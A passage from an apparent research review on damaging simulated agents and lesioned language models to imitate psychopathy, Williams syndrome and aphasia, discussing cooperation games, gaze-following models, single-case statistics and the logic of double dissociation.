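The researchers compared three kinds of agent, with 25 runs for each pairing. The first had no concern for its partner and used a fixed method of predicting the partner's moves. The second also had no concern, but kept updating its beliefs about the partner's habits. The third updated its beliefs in the same way but had concern for its partner, with λ set to 0.6. Two agents of the same unconcerned type almost never cooperated with each other, while two agents of the third type both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

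Comparing the second and third kinds of agent is a proper one-part lesion, because only λ changes. It also avoids a weakness of the food-sharing study, since the agent without concern demonstrably has a working model of its partner. But the outcome again follows from the formula. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes should give the same result. The experiment therefore shows what such a lesion does in this kind of agent, but gives little evidence that human brains are built the same way.

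Concern also made agents easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a λ of 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but cooperated anyway. It earned 0 points per round, while the partner earned 5. This looks a little like the generosity of the South African women with basolateral amygdala damage in the one-off trust game, but raising λ would not explain why women from the same group gave less than usual in the sharing task.

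Equal reductions in λ had very unequal effects on cooperation. When both agents had the same λ, reducing it from 0.7 to 0.5 lowered mutual cooperation from 99 to 83 per cent, and reducing it again to 0.3 lowered cooperation to about 20 per cent. An experimenter who tested only one reduction could conclude that concern matters very little or a great deal, depending on the size of the reduction.

The researchers also tried negative concern, which makes a partner's loss rewarding. Pairs of spiteful agents defected in every round, and pairs of purely selfish agents defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds. The two types are nearly indistinguishable in this game because defecting both earns an agent more points and hurts its partner.

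A game in which an agent must give up points to harm its partner could separate them. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to remove 3 points from its partner. A selfish agent should refuse, because it would only lose a point. An agent that weights its own payoff at 0.6 and its partner's at −0.4 would value the action at 0.6 × (−1) + (−0.4) × (−3) = 0.6, and should accept. Albarracin and colleagues did not run this game. A lesion study of Byrnes's circuit would need a similar game, because reversing the sign of the friend/enemy parameter could otherwise look the same as removing the social reward.

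Partners that reciprocate can hide a loss of concern too. With λ at 0.3, an agent that considered only the current round cooperated 47 per cent of the time with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. When the agent looked one round further ahead, it cooperated 95 per cent of the time because it could predict that cooperation would benefit it, even though its concern had not changed. A test battery should therefore include some choices that the partner can never reciprocate.

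In their discussion, the researchers call low concern with intact prediction a "coarse formal analogy" to psychopathy, which seems about right. Their agents do not share feelings, and their concern is a number that the programmer sets. Because experience never changes that number, the model can represent an adult who cares little about others, but not a child who fails to develop concern.

### The psychopath and the wallet

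Models of psychopathy specifically have tended to include more psychology but have been tested less. *A Computational Analysis of Psychopathy Based on a Network-Oriented Modeling Approach* (van Dijk and Treur, 2019) simulates a person deciding whether to steal a wallet that someone else has left in a waiting room. The thought of taking the wallet activates three states, which represent gain, empathy and fear. Gain encourages the theft, while empathy and fear discourage it. Two further states regulate empathy and fear by suppressing them.

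Each state has an activation between 0 and 1, which moves gradually towards a level set by its inputs:

dY/dt = η · [c(inputs) − Y]

Here Y is the activation, η is the speed of change and c is a function that combines the inputs. For most states, c is an S-shaped curve with a threshold, which for empathy is 0.2 in the normal person and 1.0 in the psychopath. With van Dijk and Treur's steepness, a total input of 0.6 would push empathy towards 0.84 in the normal person but only 0.11 in the psychopath.

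The simulation gives the expected result. The normal person barely prepares to take the wallet, and the psychopath steals it.

The two people differ, however, in the strengths of five connections and the thresholds of three states. For example, the connection from gain to the theft is twice as strong in the psychopath. The connection from gain to the regulator of empathy changes from slightly negative to strongly positive, so the prospect of money suppresses empathy. Van Dijk and Treur do not report what happens when only one of these eight settings changes. Perhaps doubling the attraction of money would be enough by itself, in which case the model would describe a greedy person as well as a callous one. The eight changes have 256 possible combinations, and the network is small enough to test them all.

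The researchers also chose the psychopath's connections and thresholds to produce the theft, writing that the values were "determined based on the expected pattern". They compared the model with general descriptions of psychopathy but not with numerical data. The network does not learn, so it cannot show how the condition might develop, although the researchers suggest adding fear conditioning later.

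Van Dijk and Treur place the two regulators in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and cite evidence that psychopathy impairs this region. Yet their simulated psychopath has stronger regulation of fear and empathy. If the damage weakened the regulators, as one might expect, it should feel more fear and empathy and be less likely to take the wallet.

Van Dijk and Treur included a regulator of empathy in their model to represent the important clinical finding that psychopaths can empathise but seldom do so unless it is useful. They could test the regulator with a scenario in which the psychopath would profit from understanding the wallet's owner.

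Van Dijk and Treur describe a model that Bosse, Gerritsen and Treur published in 2009 as the closest existing work. It simulates violent offenders and combines biological, psychological and social influences. They regard it as a more general model of criminal behaviour, with less detail about mental and neural processes. That makes it a less suitable precedent for simulating damage to a specific social drive.

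### Other proposed faults in psychopathy

Albarracin and colleagues also point to a Bayesian account of psychopathy, which explains lack of remorse and an inflated self-image as errors in weighing evidence. In Bayesian inference, an agent combines what it already believes with new evidence, and gives more weight to whichever it considers more precise. With a prior belief μ and evidence x, the updated belief is

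(precision of prior · μ + precision of evidence · x) / (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose a man rates his own goodness at +1 and then receives disapproval that implies a rating of −1. If he gives his prior belief and the disapproval equal precision, his new rating is 0. If he gives his prior belief nine times as much precision as the disapproval, his new rating is +0.8.

The simulation behind this account uses a charity game in which an agent built to seek both wealth and approval makes 16 choices between keeping money and donating it. The agent donated less when the modellers weakened the link it assumed between charity and approval. When they also made it more confident that its choices did not affect its own worth, it could keep the money and still judge itself favourably. Its desire for approval stayed the same throughout.

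This lesion would differ greatly from lowering arousal in Byrnes's circuit. Byrnes expects psychopaths to have a weak wish to be liked, whereas this agent values approval as much as ever but gives little weight to whether it deserves that approval. If approval became completely reliable and depended openly on each choice, the Bayesian agent should start donating, while an agent with low arousal should remain fairly indifferent. Nobody appears to have run that comparison. The charity game also has no victim whose feelings the agent could share or ignore, so it does not directly test affective empathy.

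*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes faults that are closer to damage in a reward circuit. In its framework, signs of other people's happiness and distress acquire positive or negative value partly through learning. Psychopathy could arise if the innate signals that drive this learning carry too little weight, or if the value a social cue can acquire is capped. Sadism could arise if an agent repeatedly gains something pleasant by coercing others, so that their suffering becomes rewarding.

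The proposed cause of sadism requires no change of sign in the innate circuit. An agent could start with normal sympathy and learn from its companions to enjoy others' suffering. If so, an experimenter who finds a cruel agent should check its history before concluding that one of its drives is faulty.

### Infants who learn to follow a gaze

The closest precedent for simulating Williams syndrome is *Gaze following* (Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues, 2006), which simulates an infant that learns to look where its caregiver is looking. Ten places surround the infant and caregiver, and one of them contains something interesting. When the interesting thing moves, the caregiver looks at its new location 75 per cent of the time. The infant receives a reward of 1 for looking at either the caregiver or the interesting thing, and 0 for looking at an empty place.

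The infant also gets bored. While it looks at the same thing, the reward declines as

R · e^(−t)

where R is the initial reward and t is the number of steps, each lasting about a quarter of a second. Over 15 simulations, the infant first learned to keep returning its gaze to the caregiver. It then gradually discovered that the direction of the caregiver's head predicts where to find something interesting. Nobody programmed it to follow a gaze or gave it a special module for doing so.

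Triesch and colleagues then altered the model to represent autism and Williams syndrome, based on findings about how rewarding faces are in each condition. The altered simulated infants were late to follow gazes or did so poorly.

Both too much and too little interest in faces could impair gaze following, as a simple calculation shows. If the caregiver's face starts with a normal reward of 1, it is worth 0.37 after one step, while following the caregiver's gaze brings an expected reward of 0.75, so the infant does better to look away. If the face starts at 4, it is still worth 1.47 after one step, and the infant does better to keep staring. If looking at the face is unpleasant, with a reward of −1, glancing at the caregiver and then looking in the right direction brings −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Looking at two places at random brings about 0.2, so the infant has little reason to consult the caregiver.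 These reward values are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the recovery of interest in things the infant has stopped looking at.

An experimenter could therefore work out which way to adjust the reward for faces from the time spent looking at the caregiver, which should be long in one case and short in the other, but not from poor gaze following, which is expected in both. In eye-tracking of preschoolers, children with autism and children with Williams syndrome both engage less than usual with what other people are looking at, but particular difficulty in following a gaze seems to be specific to autism. A further check is whether a model reproduces this difference, which it would not if both changes impaired gaze following equally.

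The study has clear advantages as a template because it changes the simulated infant before learning begins, records how a skill develops and includes a condition with unusually high social interest. It also separates the infant's learning algorithm from what the infant finds rewarding, much as Byrnes does.

The simulated caregiver never reacts to the infant. An infant that stares at people might receive more or less attention from them, and the model leaves out any effect of this on its development. The 75 per cent setting also has two possible meanings. It could describe a caregiver who sometimes looks at the wrong place, or a reliable caregiver whose head the infant sometimes misreads. Triesch and colleagues point out that both have the same effect in the model, so changing this setting could represent either a fault in the infant's perception or an unhelpful environment, and the infant's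 behaviour would not show which.

The simulation also has a narrow target, gaze following, and leaves out most of the Williams syndrome profile, including the tendency to approach strangers, difficulty keeping friends and fear of thunder.

### Language-model agents with removable modules

Researchers have recently begun to build simulated people from language models, adding modules for emotion, memory or beliefs about others. These agents are tempting subjects for lesion studies because an experimenter can remove a module by leaving it out of the program.

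Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, used this approach to study learned helplessness, in which people who have been unable to stop an unpleasant event later fail to stop one that they could control. They ran 20 agents based on Llama-3-70B, an open language model, through a version of a classic experiment with noise, and repeated it ten times. After uncontrollable noise, human participants had failed to escape in 50 per cent of later trials. (The paper's table labels this as the group that could stop the noise, which looks like a mistake.)

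A basic agent that could plan, remember and reflect failed in 5 per cent of trials. Adding a module for emotions, moods and personality raised the failure rate to 55 per cent, close to the human figure. The agent with all the modules failed in 53 per cent of trials. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents without the emotion module do not become helpless.

The paper's own results contradict the claim that emotion is necessary for helplessness, because either module was enough to produce it. An agent with no emotion module, but with one for thinking about itself and others, failed in 61 per cent of trials.

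The design could not have shown it, because the researchers mostly added single modules to the basic agent. A lesion study would start from the complete agent and remove a module. If either module can produce helplessness on its own, removing emotion alone might make no difference, because the other module would still produce it.

The same agents also took part in a test of helping, in which they heard another person having an epileptic seizure, in groups of two, three or six. Human participants were less likely to take responsibility in larger groups, but the basic agents almost always did so regardless of group size. When the agents had a module for imagining how events might unfold, the proportion taking responsibility fell from 100 per cent in groups of two to 62 per cent in groups of three and 38 per cent in groups of six. Adding the module therefore made the agents less helpful but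 more like the human participants. Damaging this module in a complete agent might increase helping, but that would not show that the damage had strengthened compassion.

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested a component more relevant to social drives. People tend to trust someone more after seeing that person punish selfish behaviour. Language-model agents reproduced this tendency when they had a persona and instructions to reason about their partner. Without explicit modelling of the partner, they trusted partners equally whether or not those partners had punished selfishness.

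This resembles the South African women's behaviour in the repeated trust game, although the researchers compared the agents only with ordinary human behaviour. The women could still rate the generous partner as more trustworthy. An experimenter could test whether the agents can too by asking them to rate each partner.

Language models have a disadvantage for this work because their training text probably includes descriptions of famous psychology experiments and of psychopathy itself. An agent that behaves callously after its instructions change may be imitating such a description. The basic agents did not show helplessness, which suggests that training on descriptions of an effect is not always enough to reproduce it. But a module that describes the agent as sad or powerless could prompt the model to imitate someone in that state. Agents that start with no knowledge of people, such as Yoshida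 and Man's, avoid this problem.

### How the studies compare

In the table, "one part" means the researchers report a comparison where only one component or setting differs. Learning about a partner within a game counts as partial learning, because the agent's concern for others and its general habits do not develop.

| Study | Damage to one part | Learning | Patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, food sharing | Yes: coupling, or sight of the partner's energy | Yes, from reward | None |
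| Yoshida and Man, reading expressions | Yes: decoder left untrained | Yes, from reward and its own energy | None |
| Albarracin and colleagues | Yes: concern for the partner | Partial: beliefs about the partner | None |
| Van Dijk and Treur | No: eight settings changed together | No | General descriptions, no numbers |
| Bayesian charity game | Yes: each precision varied | Partial: beliefs about itself | None in the simulation |
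| Triesch and colleagues | Rewards for looking at faces altered | Yes, from reward | Clinical findings guided the changes |
| Dong and colleagues | Mostly single modules added, not removed | Partial: memory of events | Human participants, not patients |
| *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* | Yes: model of the partner | Partial: uses the partner's past conduct | Human participants, not patients |

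## Scoring a damaged agent against patient data

To compare simulations like these with patients, an experimenter has to turn clinical tests into tasks an agent can perform, put the two sets of scores on a common scale and decide beforehand how large a loss counts as a deficit. Researchers who damage language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, have faced all three problems.

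### From a clinical test to an agent test

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test of speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. The adapted test keeps only the items that work as text, with each part rescaled to its original maximum. It also keeps the clinical cut-off of 93.8 out of 100, below which a person counts as having aphasia.

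The rescaling assumes that a model would have done as well on the missing items as on the others. The cut-off is harder to defend, because it comes from people who took the whole test, including the spoken parts. The same study also compares targeted damage with random damage of the same size, which is safer because both models take the same shortened test.

Tests of social behaviour need heavier adaptation.

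| Ability | Typical test for people | Possible test for an agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising distress | Name the emotion in a photographed face | Report a companion's energy level from its display | The display may have only one possible meaning |
| Helping at a cost | Share money with someone | Give up food at several levels of hunger | The agent has no reputation to protect |
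| Learning from punishment | Learn that a tone precedes a shock | Learn that a signal precedes a loss of energy | The agent does not sweat or startle |
| Approaching strangers | Rate photographs for approachability | Move towards an unfamiliar agent | Approaching has real consequences |

If the display is too clear, every agent will score close to 100 per cent and a mild deficit will not show. The experimenter can blur the display until intact agents make some mistakes. For the test of approach, an agent needs to grow up among several companions, because one that has met only a single companion has had no chance to learn how strangers differ from friends.

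In tests of punishment learning, researchers measure sweating because a person may expect a shock but fail to avoid it. An agent's estimate of future reward is a reasonable substitute. The network in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing study produces this estimate alongside its choice of action. If the estimate drops when the warning signal appears, the agent has learned to expect the loss, whatever it does next.

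### Seeing a partner's need and knowing about it

Yoshida and Man's agents may ignore their partner's energy level even when they can see it, so an experimenter has to measure their knowledge separately. One option is a linear probe, the simple classifier that Byrnes compares to part of his circuit. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probes can recover many properties of a model's input from its internal activity. But even a network with random connections will usually pass on a number it has just received, so a successful probe may not be evidence of what the agent has learned. The experimenter should run the same probe on an untrained network and count only the trained agent's improvement over it.

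Testing whether the agent can use information about its partner is more convincing. The experimenter adds a new action that has no effect on anyone's energy, and rewards the agent for choosing it when the partner is hungry. An agent that has already learned about its partner should learn this faster than one that has only just begun to receive the partner's energy level. If both take equally long, the original training taught the agent nothing useful about its partner, and "intact cognitive empathy" would be the wrong description.

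Experimenters should set the partner's energy at random before each question. Otherwise, even an agent that cannot see the partner's energy could beat chance by remembering when it last passed food. A fed partner has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step, so after seven steps it is more likely to be hungry than not (1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52).

### The reward for passing food

In the food-sharing task, the possessor earns reward by lowering the total of its own drive and w times its partner's drive. Each drive is 0.05 (−ln 0.95) when energy is high and 3.00 (−ln 0.05) when it is low. Setting the scaling constant β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

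Suppose the partner is hungry and the possessor is not. The possessor passes the food and its own energy stays high. With a coupling weight of 0.5,

drive before = 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55

drive after = 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.08

reward = 1.55 − 0.08 = 1.47

With a coupling weight of 0, the drive is 0.05 before and after, so the reward is 0.

Passing the food has an expected reward of 1.18 with coupling and −0.29 without it, after subtracting 0.29 for the risk that the possessor then goes hungry. Eating the food would bring 0 in both cases, because the possessor is already full and the partner stays hungry. The coupled agent should therefore pass the food and the uncoupled agent should eat it.

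When the coupled agent and its partner are both hungry, eating brings the agent 2.94 and passing the food brings it 1.47. A well-functioning agent therefore feeds itself first, so a score for helping should include only the occasions when the partner alone is hungry.

The same arithmetic complicates a test of punishment. An agent that loses its energy loses 2.94 units of reward, but gains 2.94 back when it eats. Yoshida and Man discount future reward by 1 per cent per step, so an agent that eats one step after the loss loses only 0.03 overall. Withholding food for five steps raises the net loss to 0.14. An experimenter who overlooked this might conclude that an agent cannot learn from punishment when the punishment was simply too weak.

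### An illustrative set of scores

The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe 20 intact agents and two damaged ones, one without coupling and one without sight of its partner's energy. Each standard score, in brackets, is the damaged agent's distance from the intact average, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the intact agents:

z = (agent's score − intact average) / intact SD

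| Measure | Intact agents: average and SD | No coupling | No sight of partner's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: correct reports of the partner's energy | 94%, SD 3 | 91% (−1.0) | 50% (−14.7) |
| Helping: food passed when only the partner is hungry | 85%, SD 7 | 5% (−11.4) | 50% (−5.0) |
| Selectivity: helping rate minus the rate of passing food when neither is hungry | 80 points, SD 8 | 0 points (−10.0) | 4 points (−9.5) |
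| Self-care: steps with own energy high | 98.5%, SD 1 | 99.5% (+1.0) | 95.5% (−3.0) |

The two damaged agents differ clearly in knowledge but barely in selectivity. One never passes food, and the other passes it at nearly the same rate whether or not its partner needs it, so both have selectivity near zero.

The agent without coupling roughly matches the psychopathy profile. It stops helping its partner, but it still looks after itself and detects when its partner is hungry. However, removing the coupling completely is much too severe, producing deficits of 11.4 SD for helping and 1.0 SD for knowledge of the partner's hunger. Campos and colleagues' pooled deficits in psychopathy were 0.40 SD for affective empathy and 0.22 SD for cognitive empathy.

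Part of the gap arises because the intact agents vary so little that dividing a loss by their SD makes it look very large. All 20 share one design and one upbringing and differ only in their random seeds, whereas healthy people differ in genes, age and experience. An experimenter could make the intact agents vary more by raising them with a range of coupling weights and surroundings. Even then, a standard score for passing food would not measure quite the same thing as a standard score on an empathy test.

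In the self-care column, by contrast, a small deficit could look serious to a reader who saw only the standard score. The agent that cannot see its partner's energy gives away more food than necessary and scores −3.0, but it spends only three percentage points less time well fed than the intact agents.

### Comparing one patient with a few controls

Many of the patients whom a simulation might imitate are single cases, such as SM, and researchers often compare them with a small group of healthy people. In a small group, the SD is more likely to come out too low than too high, which makes the patient look more abnormal than they are. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe the standard remedy, which John Crawford and David Howell popularised in 1998:

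t = (y − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

Here y is the patient's score, m and s are the average and SD of the n controls' scores, and t follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The resulting probability is also an estimate of the share of healthy people who would score lower than the patient.

Rittmo and McIntosh's example is DF, a patient with damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain. To most people, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. When size could be judged only by sight, this illusion measured 0.03 in DF and averaged 0.16 in 28 controls. The formula gives t = −1.72, so about 4.8 per cent of healthy people should have a weaker illusion than DF's. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 12 per cent, so one patient and 28 controls give only a rough estimate.

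For the invented agents, the formula gives t = −0.98 for the uncoupled agent's knowledge score, which means that about 17 per cent of intact agents would do worse. To fall in the lowest 5 per cent, a score has to be 1.77 SD below average when it is compared with 20 intact agents, and 2.34 SD below when it is compared with five.

A cut-off like this suits SM better than psychopathy, for which experimenters should compare group averages. If people with psychopathy average 0.40 SD below normal in affective empathy and vary as much as everyone else, only about one in ten would score low enough to count as impaired against 20 controls. An experimenter who applied the single-case rule would classify the rest as normal.

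The formula also assumes that control scores follow a normal distribution. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (2006) found that when scores were skewed and had unusually many extreme values, the test's false alarm rate could reach 9.96 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent. With ordinary standard scores, the rate reached 14.31 per cent. Scores from agents that nearly always keep themselves fed will have this kind of skewed distribution.

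### When is a difference between two abilities real?

Calling one score impaired and another spared is not enough for a dissociation. With a cut-off of −1.77, an agent that scored −1.8 for helping and −1.7 for knowledge would qualify, although the scores are practically the same. Crawford and Paul Garthwaite therefore require the difference itself to be unusual among controls. Its size in standard units is

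z_difference = (z₁ − z₂) / √(2 − 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two tests among controls. If ρ is 0.5, the difference is 0.1 for the agent just described and 10.4 for the uncoupled agent. Their significance test makes further corrections for small samples.

*Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* shows how researchers use these criteria with patients. A classical dissociation requires a deficit on only one of two tasks and an unusually large difference between performance on the two. In a strong dissociation, the patient has deficits on both tasks but performs unusually worse on one than the other. The uncoupled agent would show a classical dissociation between knowledge and helping. The agent that cannot see its partner's energy would show at most a strong dissociation, because its helping is also impaired.

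In *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite used simulated data to check two methods of detecting strong dissociations, and both rarely misclassified a healthy person. But according to Rittmo and McIntosh, the difference test becomes unreliable for severely impaired patients, whose scores on both tasks are more than 2 SD below average. When a patient scores 8 SD below average on both tasks, with no real difference between them, the false-alarm rate is nearly 35 per cent.

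Damaged agents can easily score that badly, though patients seldom do. The agent that cannot see its partner's energy scores −14.7 and −5.0. Rittmo and McIntosh's software includes a Bayesian version of the test, which allows for uncertainty about the controls' averages, SDs and correlation and gives an interval for the result. A simpler solution in simulations is to train several hundred intact agents or use milder damage.

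### Setting thresholds and matching difficulty

Two tests of unequal difficulty can produce a dissociation from damage that affects every ability equally. Suppose the chance of a correct answer depends on an agent's ability A and a test's difficulty B:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

General damage lowers the agent's ability, A, from 5 to 3. Its success rate falls from 99 to 95 per cent on an easy test (difficulty B = 0) and from 73 to 27 per cent on a hard one (B = 4). If the easy test measures knowledge and the hard one measures helping, the agent will seem to have lost its concern but kept its knowledge, even though the damage only made it less capable overall.

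Standard scores do not solve this problem. If intact agents hardly vary on the easy test, a four-point drop on that test may look like the larger deficit. The best precaution is to adjust both tests until intact agents score about 75 per cent on each, then apply general damage, such as weak noise throughout the network, and confirm that both scores fall together.

*Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* compared patients' knowledge of the short-term and long-term consequences of social behaviour. When a patient did significantly worse on one, the researchers checked whether differences in the familiarity or likelihood of the test items could explain the gap. Because they tested 19 patients individually, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. An experimenter who scores 30 damaged agents individually needs a similar correction.

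Researchers should set the thresholds using only intact agents, before damaging any. A score could count as "impaired" if it would fall in the lowest 5 per cent for intact agents and the raw loss is at least a tenth of the distance between intact and random behaviour. The second condition would remove the spurious self-care deficit.

"Spared" needs its own definition, because failing to find a loss may just mean the study was too small. The experimenter could require the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the loss to lie below some margin. For psychopathy, the margin has to be smaller than 0.40 SD, or the condition's main deficit would count as spared. Suppose the margin is 0.30 SD. With 20 intact and 20 damaged agents, the interval extends about 0.53 SD either side of the measured loss, so even groups with identical averages would fail. With 100 agents in each group, it extends 0.23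 SD, and a measured loss of up to 0.07 SD would pass. Scores that meet neither definition should count as undecided.

By this standard, the cognitive deficit of 0.22 in psychopathy would probably end up undecided. The labels suit large effects, such as the sociability of people with Williams syndrome, but comparing the sizes of the losses directly makes more sense for psychopathy.

### How aphasia researchers score damaged models

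*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of how to score a damaged agent against patient data. The study compared a damaged model with 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. Each person had named 175 pictures, and the researchers sorted the responses into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, for example, "moth" is an error of meaning, "buttercup" an error of sound and "flitterfly" an invented word.

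The researchers gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6, an open model that handles images and text, after adding noise to one of its 40 layers. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and noise strength, each with 50 random seeds.

To set the tolerance for a match, they calculated the SD of the change in each category among 156 people who had taken the test twice, and allowed the model to differ from a patient by up to two of these SDs. This standard is sensible because a model shouldn't have to match a patient's results more closely than the patient would on a retest a few weeks later. It also avoids dividing by the small SD of a group of nearly identical agents.

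The share of patients whom the model matched in at least six of the seven categories depended heavily on how the run was chosen.

| Choice of run | Patients matched |
|---|---|
| Best setting for each patient, best seed | 97.8% |
| Same setting, median result across seeds | 55.8% |
| One setting chosen at random | 13.42% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the first figure and say the method needs no fitting to individual patients. But picking the best of 200,000 runs for each patient is a kind of fitting, and they did not test whether the chosen setting predicts that patient's performance on any other task. The median is the fairer summary and is still well above the random figure, although the setting was chosen using the patient's results.

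Among patients who mainly made errors of sound, such errors made up about 38 per cent of responses, but in the model they averaged at most about 3.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model does not look up words by their sound. A social agent may similarly never reproduce some features of the patient data, and a table of those features would be more useful than a single match rate.

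Roll, Kries and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). They damaged five small language models and scored the models' text and patients' speech for the same 19 symptoms. The damaged models got stuck in repetition in 43.4 per cent of responses, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human sample. Unclear meaning was about three times as common in people. In a subset that experts had scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the rule for a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

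The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues searched for the damage that best imitates each patient, while Roll and colleagues described what damage usually does. For almost every patient, some form of damage could make a model a good imitation, even if most damage makes it fail in ways people don't. An experimenter working with a social agent should report both the best match to each patient and the usual effects of damage.

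Roll and colleagues also separate the total burden of symptoms from their mixture, a distinction that is useful for the invented scores above. In psychopathy, affective empathy accounts for 0.40 of a combined loss of 0.62 SD, or 65 per cent, compared with 11.4 of 12.4, or 92 per cent, for helping in the uncoupled agent. If helping is an acceptable stand-in for affective empathy, the agent's damage would be too selective as well as too severe.

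A scoring system needs a category for failures that no patient shows. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* trained a classifier to recognise types of aphasia and added a class called "model scrambles" for output such as stray brackets and endless loops. Human experts agreed with 90 per cent of the classifier's labels for damaged models. The equivalent in a social agent might be freezing, walking in circles or repeating one action regardless of what happens. An agent that freezes also stops feeding its partner, so without a separate category it would be scored as callous.

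## Whether a dissociation reveals separate components

If one patient lost compassion but still wanted to be liked, and another showed the opposite pattern, neuropsychologists would traditionally take this as evidence that the two drives depend on partly separate components. Byrnes derives both from one circuit, so such a pair would be strong evidence against his proposal if the inference were reliable. Researchers have tested the inference by damaging artificial systems whose structure they already knew.

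### The classical argument

Double dissociation dates from 1955, when the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber was studying the temporal lobes. Damage there makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that Teuber wanted a second case, with damage elsewhere, in which touch failed and sight survived, to rule out the possibility that sight was simply more vulnerable.

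If damage can remove ability A without B, and B without A, then each seems to need something the other doesn't. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice examined this argument at length in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. In a well-known example from reading, a patient called KT could read every regular and invented word in a test, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that the brain has one route for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules.

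Davies lists three assumptions behind this kind of reasoning. The first is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. The second is that damage can weaken or delete components but cannot add new ones, so the rest work as before. The third is that all healthy people have the same components. The second assumption is doubtful for a condition present from birth, because the undamaged parts develop differently. Even in an adult network, other parts may compensate for the damage.

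Damage to a single component can also produce opposite patterns. Suppose two abilities draw on the same resource. Mild damage leaves the first ability at 90 per cent and the second at 70, while severe damage leaves them at 20 and 40. The mildly damaged patient is better at the first ability than the second, and the reverse is true of the severely damaged patient, although the two patients differ only in how much of the resource they have left.

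Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes how to rule this out. In the example, the mildly damaged patient does better than the other on both abilities. If both abilities decline as the resource shrinks, the patient with less of it cannot do better on either. A convincing double dissociation therefore requires each patient to do better than the other on one ability. KT and WB meet this requirement, since KT was better at invented words and WB at irregular ones.

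### A memory circuit and a microprocessor

We can rule out a single shared resource without knowing what the separate parts do, or even whether each task has its own part. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, showed this with a memory circuit made of seven logic gates. Given a stream of the letters *a* and *b*, the circuit can either repeat each letter as it arrives or hold on to one letter and ignore the rest.

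Chater and Ganis worked out what the circuit would do after each of 30 faults, such as a cut wire or a gate stuck at one value. Five faults abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and 16 abolished both. Someone who saw only these results might infer that the circuit has a module for repeating, a module for holding and a switch that chooses between them.

The circuit has no separate modules for repeating and holding. The closest it has are a group of gates that lets letters in and a group that stores the latest one, and both tasks use both groups. A fault can still disrupt only one task, because the two tasks need the same part to do different things. For instance, one fault makes the output stick at *b* once a *b* has arrived. This ruins repeating, which requires the circuit to keep changing, but not holding, which requires it to store a letter only once.

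Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They used an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which has 3,510 transistors of the relevant type. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

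Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. That leaves at most 385 transistors that mattered to some games but not others. Some of these stopped only one game, which by the classical argument would suggest separate components for Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

That conclusion is partly correct, since Donkey Kong needs some transistors that Space Invaders does not, at least to start up. But no transistor is dedicated to running Donkey Kong. Each helps carry out a simple operation such as adding two numbers, and a game depends on whichever operations its code uses. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a game-specific transistor "grossly misleading" and doubt that the results would carry over to other games.

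Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesioning a microprocessor if they could have made it repeat a single mathematical operation instead of running video games. An experimenter can similarly test a social agent on narrow skills, such as noticing that a companion is hungry. This is a better test than whether the agent keeps its friends, because friendship, like a video game, uses almost every part of the system at once.

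### Networks that learned to read

Most work on this question has used connectionist networks, in which simple units pass activity to each other through connections that change with training. Wood in 1978 and Sartori in 1988 made the first attempts to obtain dissociations, using networks with only a few units. Shallice was not persuaded, because he thought single units mattered far too much in such small networks. He wrote that nobody had yet produced a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network, where processing is spread across many units.

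In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a larger network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. They wanted to reproduce deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". These patients also confuse words that look alike, and some of their errors resemble the right word in both appearance and meaning, such as reading "cat" as "rat".

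The damaged network made the same mixture of errors, and it did so after damage to almost any part. Damage near the output, where the network represents meaning, sometimes caused purely visual errors, which surprised the researchers. The usual explanation is that the network settles into one of several stable patterns, each standing for a word's meaning. Damage anywhere can shift the boundaries between these patterns, so the network settles into a neighbouring one. A patient's mixture of errors may therefore be little help in locating the damage. An experimenter who finds a callous agent has the same problem, since several faults in Byrnes's circuit would make an agent callous.

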